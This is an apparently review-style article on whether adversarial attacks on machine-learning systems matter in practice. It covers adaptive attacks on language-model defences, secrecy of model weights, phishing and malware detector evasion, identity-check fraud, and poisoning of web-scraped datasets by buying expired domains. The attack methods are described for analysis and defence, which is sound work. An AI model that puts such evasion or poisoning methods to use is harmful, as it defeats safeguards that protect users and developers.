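Most defences now aim to protect language models, and they have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past defences that had looked strong against fixed sets of attacks, and concludes that such results alone are no evidence of robustness. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the problem of small changes to pictures, on which progress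 had already been slow. For pictures, researchers can at least agree on a limit to the size of the change and count errors.

Recent papers differ widely in how much the attackers they test know about the defence. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), which measures how easily attackers can mislead language models that grade answers, leaves attackers who know the defence to future work. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the attacker the defence's prompts and decision rules and up to ten rounds of queries, but not the defence's weights. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) tries two adaptive attacks on its defence and reports the worse result. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes its own adaptive attack as minimal, but the attack still showed that tests with an attacker unaware of the defence had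 greatly overstated the defence's strength.

"Adaptive" is as vague a term as "black-box". A paper that reports an "adaptive" test may have used anything from a slightly modified old attack to a determined search by someone with full access.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system. Modern ciphers follow this principle, with a published method and only a short key kept secret. *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020) applies the principle to machine learning and calls any defence that fails against adaptive attacks "security by obscurity", since such a defence works only while attackers don't understand it.

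Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and attackers cannot extract it through queries. A fixed random number added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker who knows what the output should be can find the number by subtraction. Fresh random choices for each input meet both conditions. A defence that meets both can still fail, as the randomly resized pictures showed, since the attacker succeeded there without learning the random choices.

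It is unclear whether a model's weights count as the method or the key. *Increased security through open source* (2008) raises the similar question of whether the principle covers only a software system's design or also its implementation. Athalye and colleagues would let a defender keep the weights secret but would assume that the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries.

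Weights are still a poor key. Changing a good cipher's key makes the old one useless, but replacing weights means training the model again, and old attacks may still work on the new version. In Katzir and Elovici's experiment, the average adversarial example still fooled 36 percent of the retrained networks. Weights come somewhat closer to meeting the second condition, since attackers have recovered small models and single layers through queries but not an entire large network. But attackers can often use a surrogate or a few hundred queries instead of the weights.

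### The case for some secrecy

Secrecy can still make an attack harder. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) disputes Kerckhoffs's principle and treats security as a game in which neither side knows everything about the other. On this view, defenders give up an advantage if they assume that attackers know everything. The clearest example in its favour is Drebin, the Android malware detector, where hiding most of the features almost completely stopped the poisoning attack.

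Secrecy does little against attackers who can afford to fail, but it can deter one for whom failure is expensive. Suppose it lowers the chance of success from 95 to 30 percent. If a failure costs the attacker an amount $C$ and a success brings in $V$, a single attempt pays only when

$$pV>(1-p)\,C,$$

where $p$ is the chance of success. At 95 percent, the attempt pays as long as the loss is less than 19 times the gain. At 30 percent, it pays only if the loss is less than 0.43 times the gain.

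*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) mostly warns against relying on secrecy as the main protection, rather than using it as one measure among many. That fits the evidence from machine learning, but secrecy also has a drawback for the defender. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) argues from economics and human behaviour, and recalls that software companies used to deny flaws and leave them unfixed when nobody published them. It adds that AI companies have begun to use similar arguments to justify keeping their models secret. The designers of all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had made their code available. If they had kept it secret, the defences would have been just as weak, but outsiders would have found the weaknesses much harder to discover.

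A defender can get the benefits of both approaches by testing the system against people who know everything about it, then withholding some details from attackers. If those details leak, the defender has already measured how much protection remains.

### Open weights and products built on them

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can attack the model with full knowledge, so any defence built into it has to withstand adaptive white-box attacks. An attacker can run a downloaded copy privately, so the developer can't limit queries or detect failed attempts. The developer can't recall the copies either. Publishing the weights also lets independent researchers search for the same faults, but this helps users only if somebody fixes the faults and the users install the new version.

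The secrets a company keeps when it builds a product on an open model may protect it less than they appear to. For the image classifiers that Arakelyan and colleagues tested, an attacker with the public backbone would do nearly as well as one with full knowledge, even if the company hid its dataset, added layers and final parameters. Hiding the backbone's name would add little protection if the company had chosen from a short list of popular ones. A modern cipher key has at least $2^{128}$ possible values, but with only 21 candidate backbones, an attacker who can query the product could build an altered picture on each and see which pictures work.

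Retraining the whole backbone protects a model more than hiding the backbone's name, because it made the surrogate attacks in the study much weaker. Retraining may still not be enough, since Arakelyan and colleagues report that the backbone-only attack stayed effective whether or not the developer had retrained the backbone. The study covered only image classifiers, so products built on open language models may behave differently. The company can monitor queries to its product and suspend accounts, but this does little against an attacker who prepares the picture on a private copy of the backbone.

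## Whether these attacks happen outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, usually against models they had chosen for the purpose. Criminals want money or access, and will fool a model only if that is the easiest way to get it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not made defences against adversarial attacks a priority. The team, from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients. They do not treat this as proof, and answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

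### Phishing pages that a detector was unsure about

A phishing page imitates a trusted website, such as a bank's login page, to steal passwords. A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from a deep-learning detector that it had in commercial use. The detector combines several models that examine different aspects of a page's appearance, and it sends the pages it is unsure about to human analysts. The researchers went through uncertain cases from July 2022. According to NIST, there were 4,600 of them, and the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them. (The researchers' slides put the month's uncertain pages at about 9,000, so the smaller figure may cover only some of them.)

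The makers of the 100 pages had used methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images, and the researchers saw no sign that they had used optimisation. People can still recognise a slightly blurred logo, but it may no longer match what the detector learned. Most of the uncertain pages were uncertain simply because they looked unlike anything in the training data.

The 100 pages came from a small subset that the researchers examined by hand, so 100 out of 4,600 does not estimate how often phishers try to evade detectors. The uncertain pages are also unlikely to include the strongest attacks, because an attacker who knows the model's gradient could push a page's score well past the decision boundary. The detector would then confidently classify the page as legitimate, and no analyst would see it.

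An evasive page also has to fool a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed screenshots to 470 people in the United States and asked them how legitimate each page looked. Half of the participants saw ordinary phishing pages and recognised 51 percent of them. The other half saw pages that had evaded a detector, including some of the 100 from the commercial study, and recognised 63 percent of those. The ordinary pages therefore fooled people 49 percent of the time and the evasive ones 37 percent. A phisher who blurs a logo comes out ahead only if the page gets past detectors at least 1.3 times as often as before. (The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so both kinds of page would probably fool more people in daily life.)

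Yuan and colleagues also made their own evasive pages, which got past a detector they had trained. People recognised 85 percent of the pages with added typing errors, but only 50 to 56 percent of those with extra images at the bottom, a visible password or a new background picture. The last three changes did not make people noticeably more suspicious, and an attacker can make them without computing a gradient.

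Phishers can also leave the logo out. Some detectors recognise a brand's logo and check whether the page is on that brand's website, so they have nothing to check if there is no logo. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness* (2024), based on a manual analysis of 6,000 detection failures, lists omitting the logo as one of several simple strategies. *TraceScope* (2026) reports that existing detectors caught at most about 12 percent of pages without logos. One page, aimed at Korean speakers, had little more than fields for an email address and a password and a warning that the account was restricted. *TraceScope*'s proposed system caught 56 percent, using the page's appearance and other evidence, such as hidden code.

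The makers of the older detectors wanted to find pages that steal passwords, but built systems that find known logos on the wrong websites. This is the same kind of gap as in the toy spam filter, but here it comes from the design as well as from training.

### The model as one part of a system

Companies rarely rely on a single model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system combines the results of several layers and delays its response, which seriously hinders query attacks because a spammer may never learn which action was detected or whether a model was involved.

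Counting queries also leaves out the attacker's time. In 2021, a contest asked teams to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. A criminal might well prefer the third team's method, because saving several days of work can matter more than saving a few hundred queries.

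Research papers seldom discuss this trade-off. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

### Rules that real attackers do not follow

Most laboratory tests hand the attacker a randomly chosen input and allow only a small change to it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product that somebody would want to attack under such a rule, and found no compelling example. They sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

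| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can detect | No compelling example |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that looks normal to a person | A disguise that gets someone past both a camera and a guard |
| Anything that carries the necessary content | Spam, or malware that still works |
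| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

In the boxing example, the viewers want the pirate to succeed. They will put up with cropping, a wide border or a recording of somebody's television screen, so the pirate has no reason to limit how much each pixel changes. Similarly, a spammer writes whatever gets through the filter and still advertises the product, rather than starting from a randomly chosen message.

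A limit on how much each pixel can change is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, yet hardly anybody would see the difference. A real attacker could use this change even though a test with a small limit would exclude it.

Hidden changes have become more useful since Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018, because a dishonest seller may now want to influence an AI shopping assistant without putting off the human buyer. Even so, the change doesn't have to be invisible, as Qian and Kang showed with the "Best Deal" label in their simulated shop.

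### What companies let outsiders see and change

Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2024). About a third (32.8 percent) said outsiders could send inputs to their model and see its outputs, but not see the model or its training data. A quarter (25.1 percent) gave outsiders no access at all. Only 4.1 percent let outsiders both see the model and send it inputs, as white-box evasion requires, while 34.6 percent gave them the access needed for black-box evasion.

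The respondents also said how many queries an outsider could send:

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| No limit | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Grosse and colleagues note that many published attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few companies set their limit in that range. An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where there is no limit, so this mismatch matters less than it seems. The rows from 1,000 queries upwards add up to 24.1 percent.

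The 4.1 percent may understate what attackers know. Almost half of the respondents (48.1 percent) fine-tuned models from outside their company. If such a model is public, an attacker may already have most of the product's parameters, as in the experiments of Arakelyan and colleagues. However, about half of the respondents worked with only 10 to 1,000 features. In the linear classifier, the advantage of knowing the weights was 100-fold with 10,000 features but would be only 10-fold with 100.

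The survey relies on people's reports about their own systems, and its margin of error is about 6 percentage points. The researchers also did not seek out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the figures are little evidence about products built on chatbots.

### Files that must run and patterns that must survive printing

An attack on a digital picture can set each pixel separately, but most other inputs are less flexible. Suppose a detector of malicious network traffic uses three features: packet count, total bytes and average packet size. A connection with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has an average of 500. Following the gradient may mean lowering the total to 4,500 and raising the average to 550 while leaving the packet count unchanged, but no real connection can have those numbers, because 4,500 bytes in 10 packets gives an average of 450.

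Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, describe the realistic attacker's problem as a search for a short sequence of changes $T$ to a real object $z$:

$$\min_T |T|\quad\text{such that}\quad H\big(\phi(T(z))\big)=t\ \text{ and }\ T(z)\ \text{satisfies}\ \gamma.$$

Here φ converts the object into features, $H$ is the classifier, $t$ is the answer the attacker wants, and γ is the set of conditions the altered object must meet. For malware, $z$ is the program file, which must still run and do its damage. The attacker usually cannot work backwards from a list of features to a file that has them, so the practical method is to change the file, compute its features and check whether the classifier's answer has changed.

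Projected gradient descent altered a list of malware features in 0.002 seconds, while a method that altered the malware files themselves took 45.3 seconds per file. That is easily fast enough for a criminal, who could alter 1,000 files in about 13 hours. The delay is a bigger problem for a defender who wants to use adversarial training, because altering 50,000 files would take 26 days.

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training a model on unrealistic adversarial examples, which are quick to generate, protects it against realistic ones. It did for network traffic, but it helped little or not at all for text and malware, however many examples they used. The unrealistic malware attacks changed the features in different directions from the realistic attacks, and by much less. A malware detector can therefore look well defended in a standard test and still be vulnerable to realistic attacks.

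Printed patterns have to work at different distances, from different angles and in different light. An attacker can account for this by averaging the gradient over many simulated views, much as Athalye and colleagues averaged over random resizing. NIST lists successful demonstrations with stickers on road signs and with printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition.

Such demonstrations may still depend on conditions that an attacker cannot control. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, discusses a printed hat patch that stops a system from recognising the wearer's face. The patch worked much less well on other recognition models, and it may attract attention that the wearer wants to avoid because it looks strange. An attack on a voice-recognition system appeared to need a room of known size and a specific distance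 between speaker and microphone.

### Cheaper ways to get the same result

In many papers on road signs, the attacker wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues observe that this person could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway. Raff and colleagues argue similarly that anyone who can secretly alter a medical scan could more easily alter the patient's record. Malware authors can use ready-made "packing" tools, which disguise a file's contents, instead of searching for an adversarial example.

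Raff and colleagues also calculate when a company should accept a less accurate model in return for resistance to attacks. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy that the resistant model gives up, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the resistant model makes errors on attacked inputs no more often than on others. If all errors cost the same and extra training costs nothing, the resistant model is worthwhile when

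$$pA>z.$$

The most resistant CIFAR-10 network loses 5.9 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs, so by this formula it is worth using only if more than 5.9 percent of inputs are attacks. The threshold rises to 7.3 percent if the calculation uses the network's actual robust accuracy of about 75 percent. If a successful attack also does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to 0.8 percent. A bank might therefore want a resistant model when a photo-sorting service would not.

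Raff and colleagues recommend that most companies try other measures first. A company can require an account to send queries, retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and have people check a random sample of its answers. These measures work even if the company doesn't know how an attacker found the fault, but they help less if attacks transfer well to the retrained model.

### Crimes, demonstrations and leaks

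Lists of real-world attacks often mix crimes with tests by researchers, so the table separates the two. Most of the cases come from NIST and from Raff and colleagues, and the phishing cases come from the studies above.

| Case | Who acted, and with what knowledge | Did they exploit a learned error? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered phishing pages, 2022 | Criminals, whose knowledge of the detector is unknown | Yes, with altered images | Losses unknown |
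| Phishing pages without logos, described in 2026 | Criminals, who needed to know only that detectors look for logos | Partly, since the design also relies on logos | Losses unknown |
| Attempts to fool ID.me, 2020 | People seeking benefits by fraud, who knew that it checks faces | In some attempts, probably | Number of successes unknown |
| Wigs and fake licences at ID.me, 2022 | One suspect, according to prosecutors | Unclear | Part of an alleged $2.5 million fraud |
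| False tax invoices in China, reported in 2021 | Criminals with stolen photographs | Probably, with deepfake video | $77 million |
| Microsoft's Tay chatbot, 2016 | Twitter users, who needed to know only that it learned from them | Yes, they created the error by poisoning | Racist posts and a public backlash |
| Cylance's malware detector | Researchers who reverse-engineered the product | Yes | None known, since they reported it |
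| Proofpoint's spam filter | Researchers who built a surrogate from data in email headers and other metadata | Yes | None known |

ID.me, which checks people's identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, showed images or videos of somebody else, or used deepfakes, which are synthetic images or recordings of a person. They were trying to claim unemployment benefits that governments had introduced during the pandemic. The figure includes only the attempts that ID.me noticed, and it does not separate those that succeeded from those that failed.

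The wig case is harder to classify. Prosecutors said that a New Jersey man wore various wigs while using ID.me to verify fake driving licences. If he wore the same wig in the licence photograph and the live picture, a model that matched the two faces was correct. The error would then be accepting the fake licence, or failing to notice that the same face appeared under several names.

In the Chinese case, the criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a live face check, then submitted false invoices in the victims' names. The fraud relied on stolen identities and probably also on a failure of the model that was supposed to recognise a live person. Raff and colleagues suggest that in-person registration and a cryptographic key would have prevented much of the fraud. They are probably right, but the model's error still mattered, because the scheme could not have worked in this form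 if the check had rejected the deepfakes.

The researchers who studied Cylance's malware detector found a list of features that the company used to avoid blocking harmless programs, and copied some of them into malicious files. Spammers had long used a similar trick, adding innocent words to their messages. Customers can install the detector on their own computers, so the researchers could study it without Cylance's help. Raff and colleagues consider this one of the few cases in which making the model more resistant to attack was among the only workable remedies.

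*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a more recent attack on a malware detection system in actual use. The attack uses the gradient to choose promising changes to a file, then tests many combinations. Testing more combinations helped only up to a point, because the attack had already used the gradient to find the important places. The researchers acknowledge that criminals might use random search instead.

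Some reported cases involve no attack on machine learning. One company left its face-recognition service's training data and code open to anyone through a misconfigured web service. That could have helped a white-box attacker, but the failure was in ordinary computer security. Raff and colleagues also list Google's 2011 accusation that Microsoft's Bing was copying its search results, although such copying doesn't require machine learning.

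Raff and colleagues searched for real cases in which attackers with partial or little knowledge had poisoned a model, and found none. This is less surprising because they excluded cases that relied only on human effort, such as Tay. Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which practitioners did report poisoning and evasion. The two groups disagree partly about what counts as an attack.

### Reasons to expect more attacks than the record contains

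A successful evasion attack raises no alarm, because the detector treats the input as harmless. The victim may later discover a theft without learning that an altered file made it possible. Even an investigator who has the file may be unable to tell whether the attacker made it with gradients or by random search. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this and call for forensic methods that could distinguish the two. Until such methods exist, the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that gradient attacks are rare.

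The phrase "real attackers don't compute gradients" is also narrower than it seems, because a phisher who blurs a logo exploits a difference between the learned rule and the intended one, just as projected gradient descent does. The evidence suggests that criminals do well with simple methods against today's detectors. If developers fixed the weaknesses that these methods exploit, some criminals would have more reason to try more difficult ones. Public models would help them by serving as surrogates, as they did in the commercial transfer tests of 2026.

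Labour may be the largest remaining cost. Konstantin Berlin, who was head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common mark, rather than the optimisation. AI agents can now do much of this kind of programming.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) describes how far these costs have fallen. Phishers once had to choose between sending many generic messages and writing a few careful ones for selected victims. A language model can now tailor messages to many people at once. At the review's quoted price of 75 cents per million input tokens for GPT-5.4 mini, reading 1,000 web pages of 2,000 tokens each would cost $1.50. Agents can also run programs, detect failures and try again, which is most of what a query attack requires.

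Cheaper labour also makes other kinds of fraud cheaper, so it does not necessarily favour adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues report that voice-cloning systems need as little as three seconds of recorded speech, and that voice-verification systems had error rates of up to 23 percent on high-quality synthetic speech. A criminal might use an AI agent to impersonate more people instead of crafting adversarial examples. Agents more clearly increase the harm from a successful attack, because an agent that misreads a web page may open files or move money before anyone checks, whereas a fooled classifier returns a wrong label.

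### Poisoning data collected from the web

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker may be able to poison a large dataset without breaking into anything. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses use domain names that have since expired. Anyone who buys such a name can put a different picture at the old address, and developers who download the dataset later will get the new picture with the old caption.

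The researchers calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 40,000 pictures, or 0.01 percent of one dataset of 400 million, for about 60 dollars. The attacker would need to know only which list of pictures developers use, and these lists are public. The researchers did not show that anyone had carried out the attack.

The distributor of a list can prevent this substitution by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does, for every picture. Developers then discard any picture that no longer matches its code, but they also lose pictures that a website has merely resized or compressed. The check does not protect against pictures that were already harmful when someone compiled the list. Raff and colleagues recommend a similar signature for each example and its label, which also protects only data that the company has already collected.

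Grosse and colleagues see a mismatch between research and practice partly because 13 of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review let the attacker change 10 to 30 percent of the training data, while few companies draw that share from public sources. Since 2023, the experiments with 250 poisoned documents have weakened this argument by making smaller shares look more dangerous, at least for simple backdoors in language models. Those results do not carry over directly to image models.

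When training data come from the web, access to the final dataset is also the wrong thing to measure, because an outsider may have been able to change the data before they were collected. In the survey, 71.6 percent of respondents said that outsiders could not access their training data. About one in ten of that group took more than three quarters of their data from public sources, which leaves them open to this kind of attack. Nearly half of the group (47.1 percent) used no public data, so the attack cannot reach them.

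Raff and colleagues rate poisoning as unrealistic for the average company, partly because an attacker who has to modify a lot of data could use the effort better elsewhere. That reasoning holds for a company with its own carefully labelled records, but it is much weaker for a developer who trains on web data, because the attacker may need little data and little money. The attacker must still get the planted material through the developer's filters and make its effect survive later training.

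### Plausibility in different settings

The same method can be easy in one setting and pointless in another. These assessments combine the documented cases with the access and constraints that attackers usually face:

| Setting | What the attacker can usually do | Main difficulty | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and phishing | Write any message or page, and try again | Passing several checks and still persuading people | Simple evasion already happens |
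| Malware detectors that customers install | Test files on a private copy | Keeping the program working | High for skilled attackers, though packing may be easier |
| Detection of network intrusions | Change traffic without seeing the detector's answers | Features that depend on one another | Moderate for simple changes, low for gradient attacks |
| Remote identity checks | Choose the documents, pictures and video | Checks for a live person and for repeated faces | High for impersonation, less clear for tiny image changes |
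| Road signs | Alter or remove the sign | Distance, light and lack of profit | Low, since ordinary sabotage is easier |
| Assistants that read web pages and pictures | Put material where the assistant will find it | Unknown models and other safeguards | Moderate, and more serious when the assistant can act |
| Models trained on web data | Publish pages or buy expired domains | Filters and later training | High for planting data, uncertain for a lasting effect |

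Gradient attacks on intrusion detection systems are unlikely outside the laboratory because outsiders normally have access to neither the model nor its outputs. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the practical threat is blind changes, which require no queries or knowledge of the model. It also repeats the earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but reports no new search for such cases.

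The target can matter as much as the setting. Raff and colleagues advise three groups to prepare for attacks that most companies can treat as unlikely: governments and their suppliers, organisations such as banks where one successful attack pays very well, and companies whose models other businesses build into their own products. An attacker who finds a fault in one of these shared models can try it on every business that uses the model, which spreads the effort of a difficult attack over many victims.
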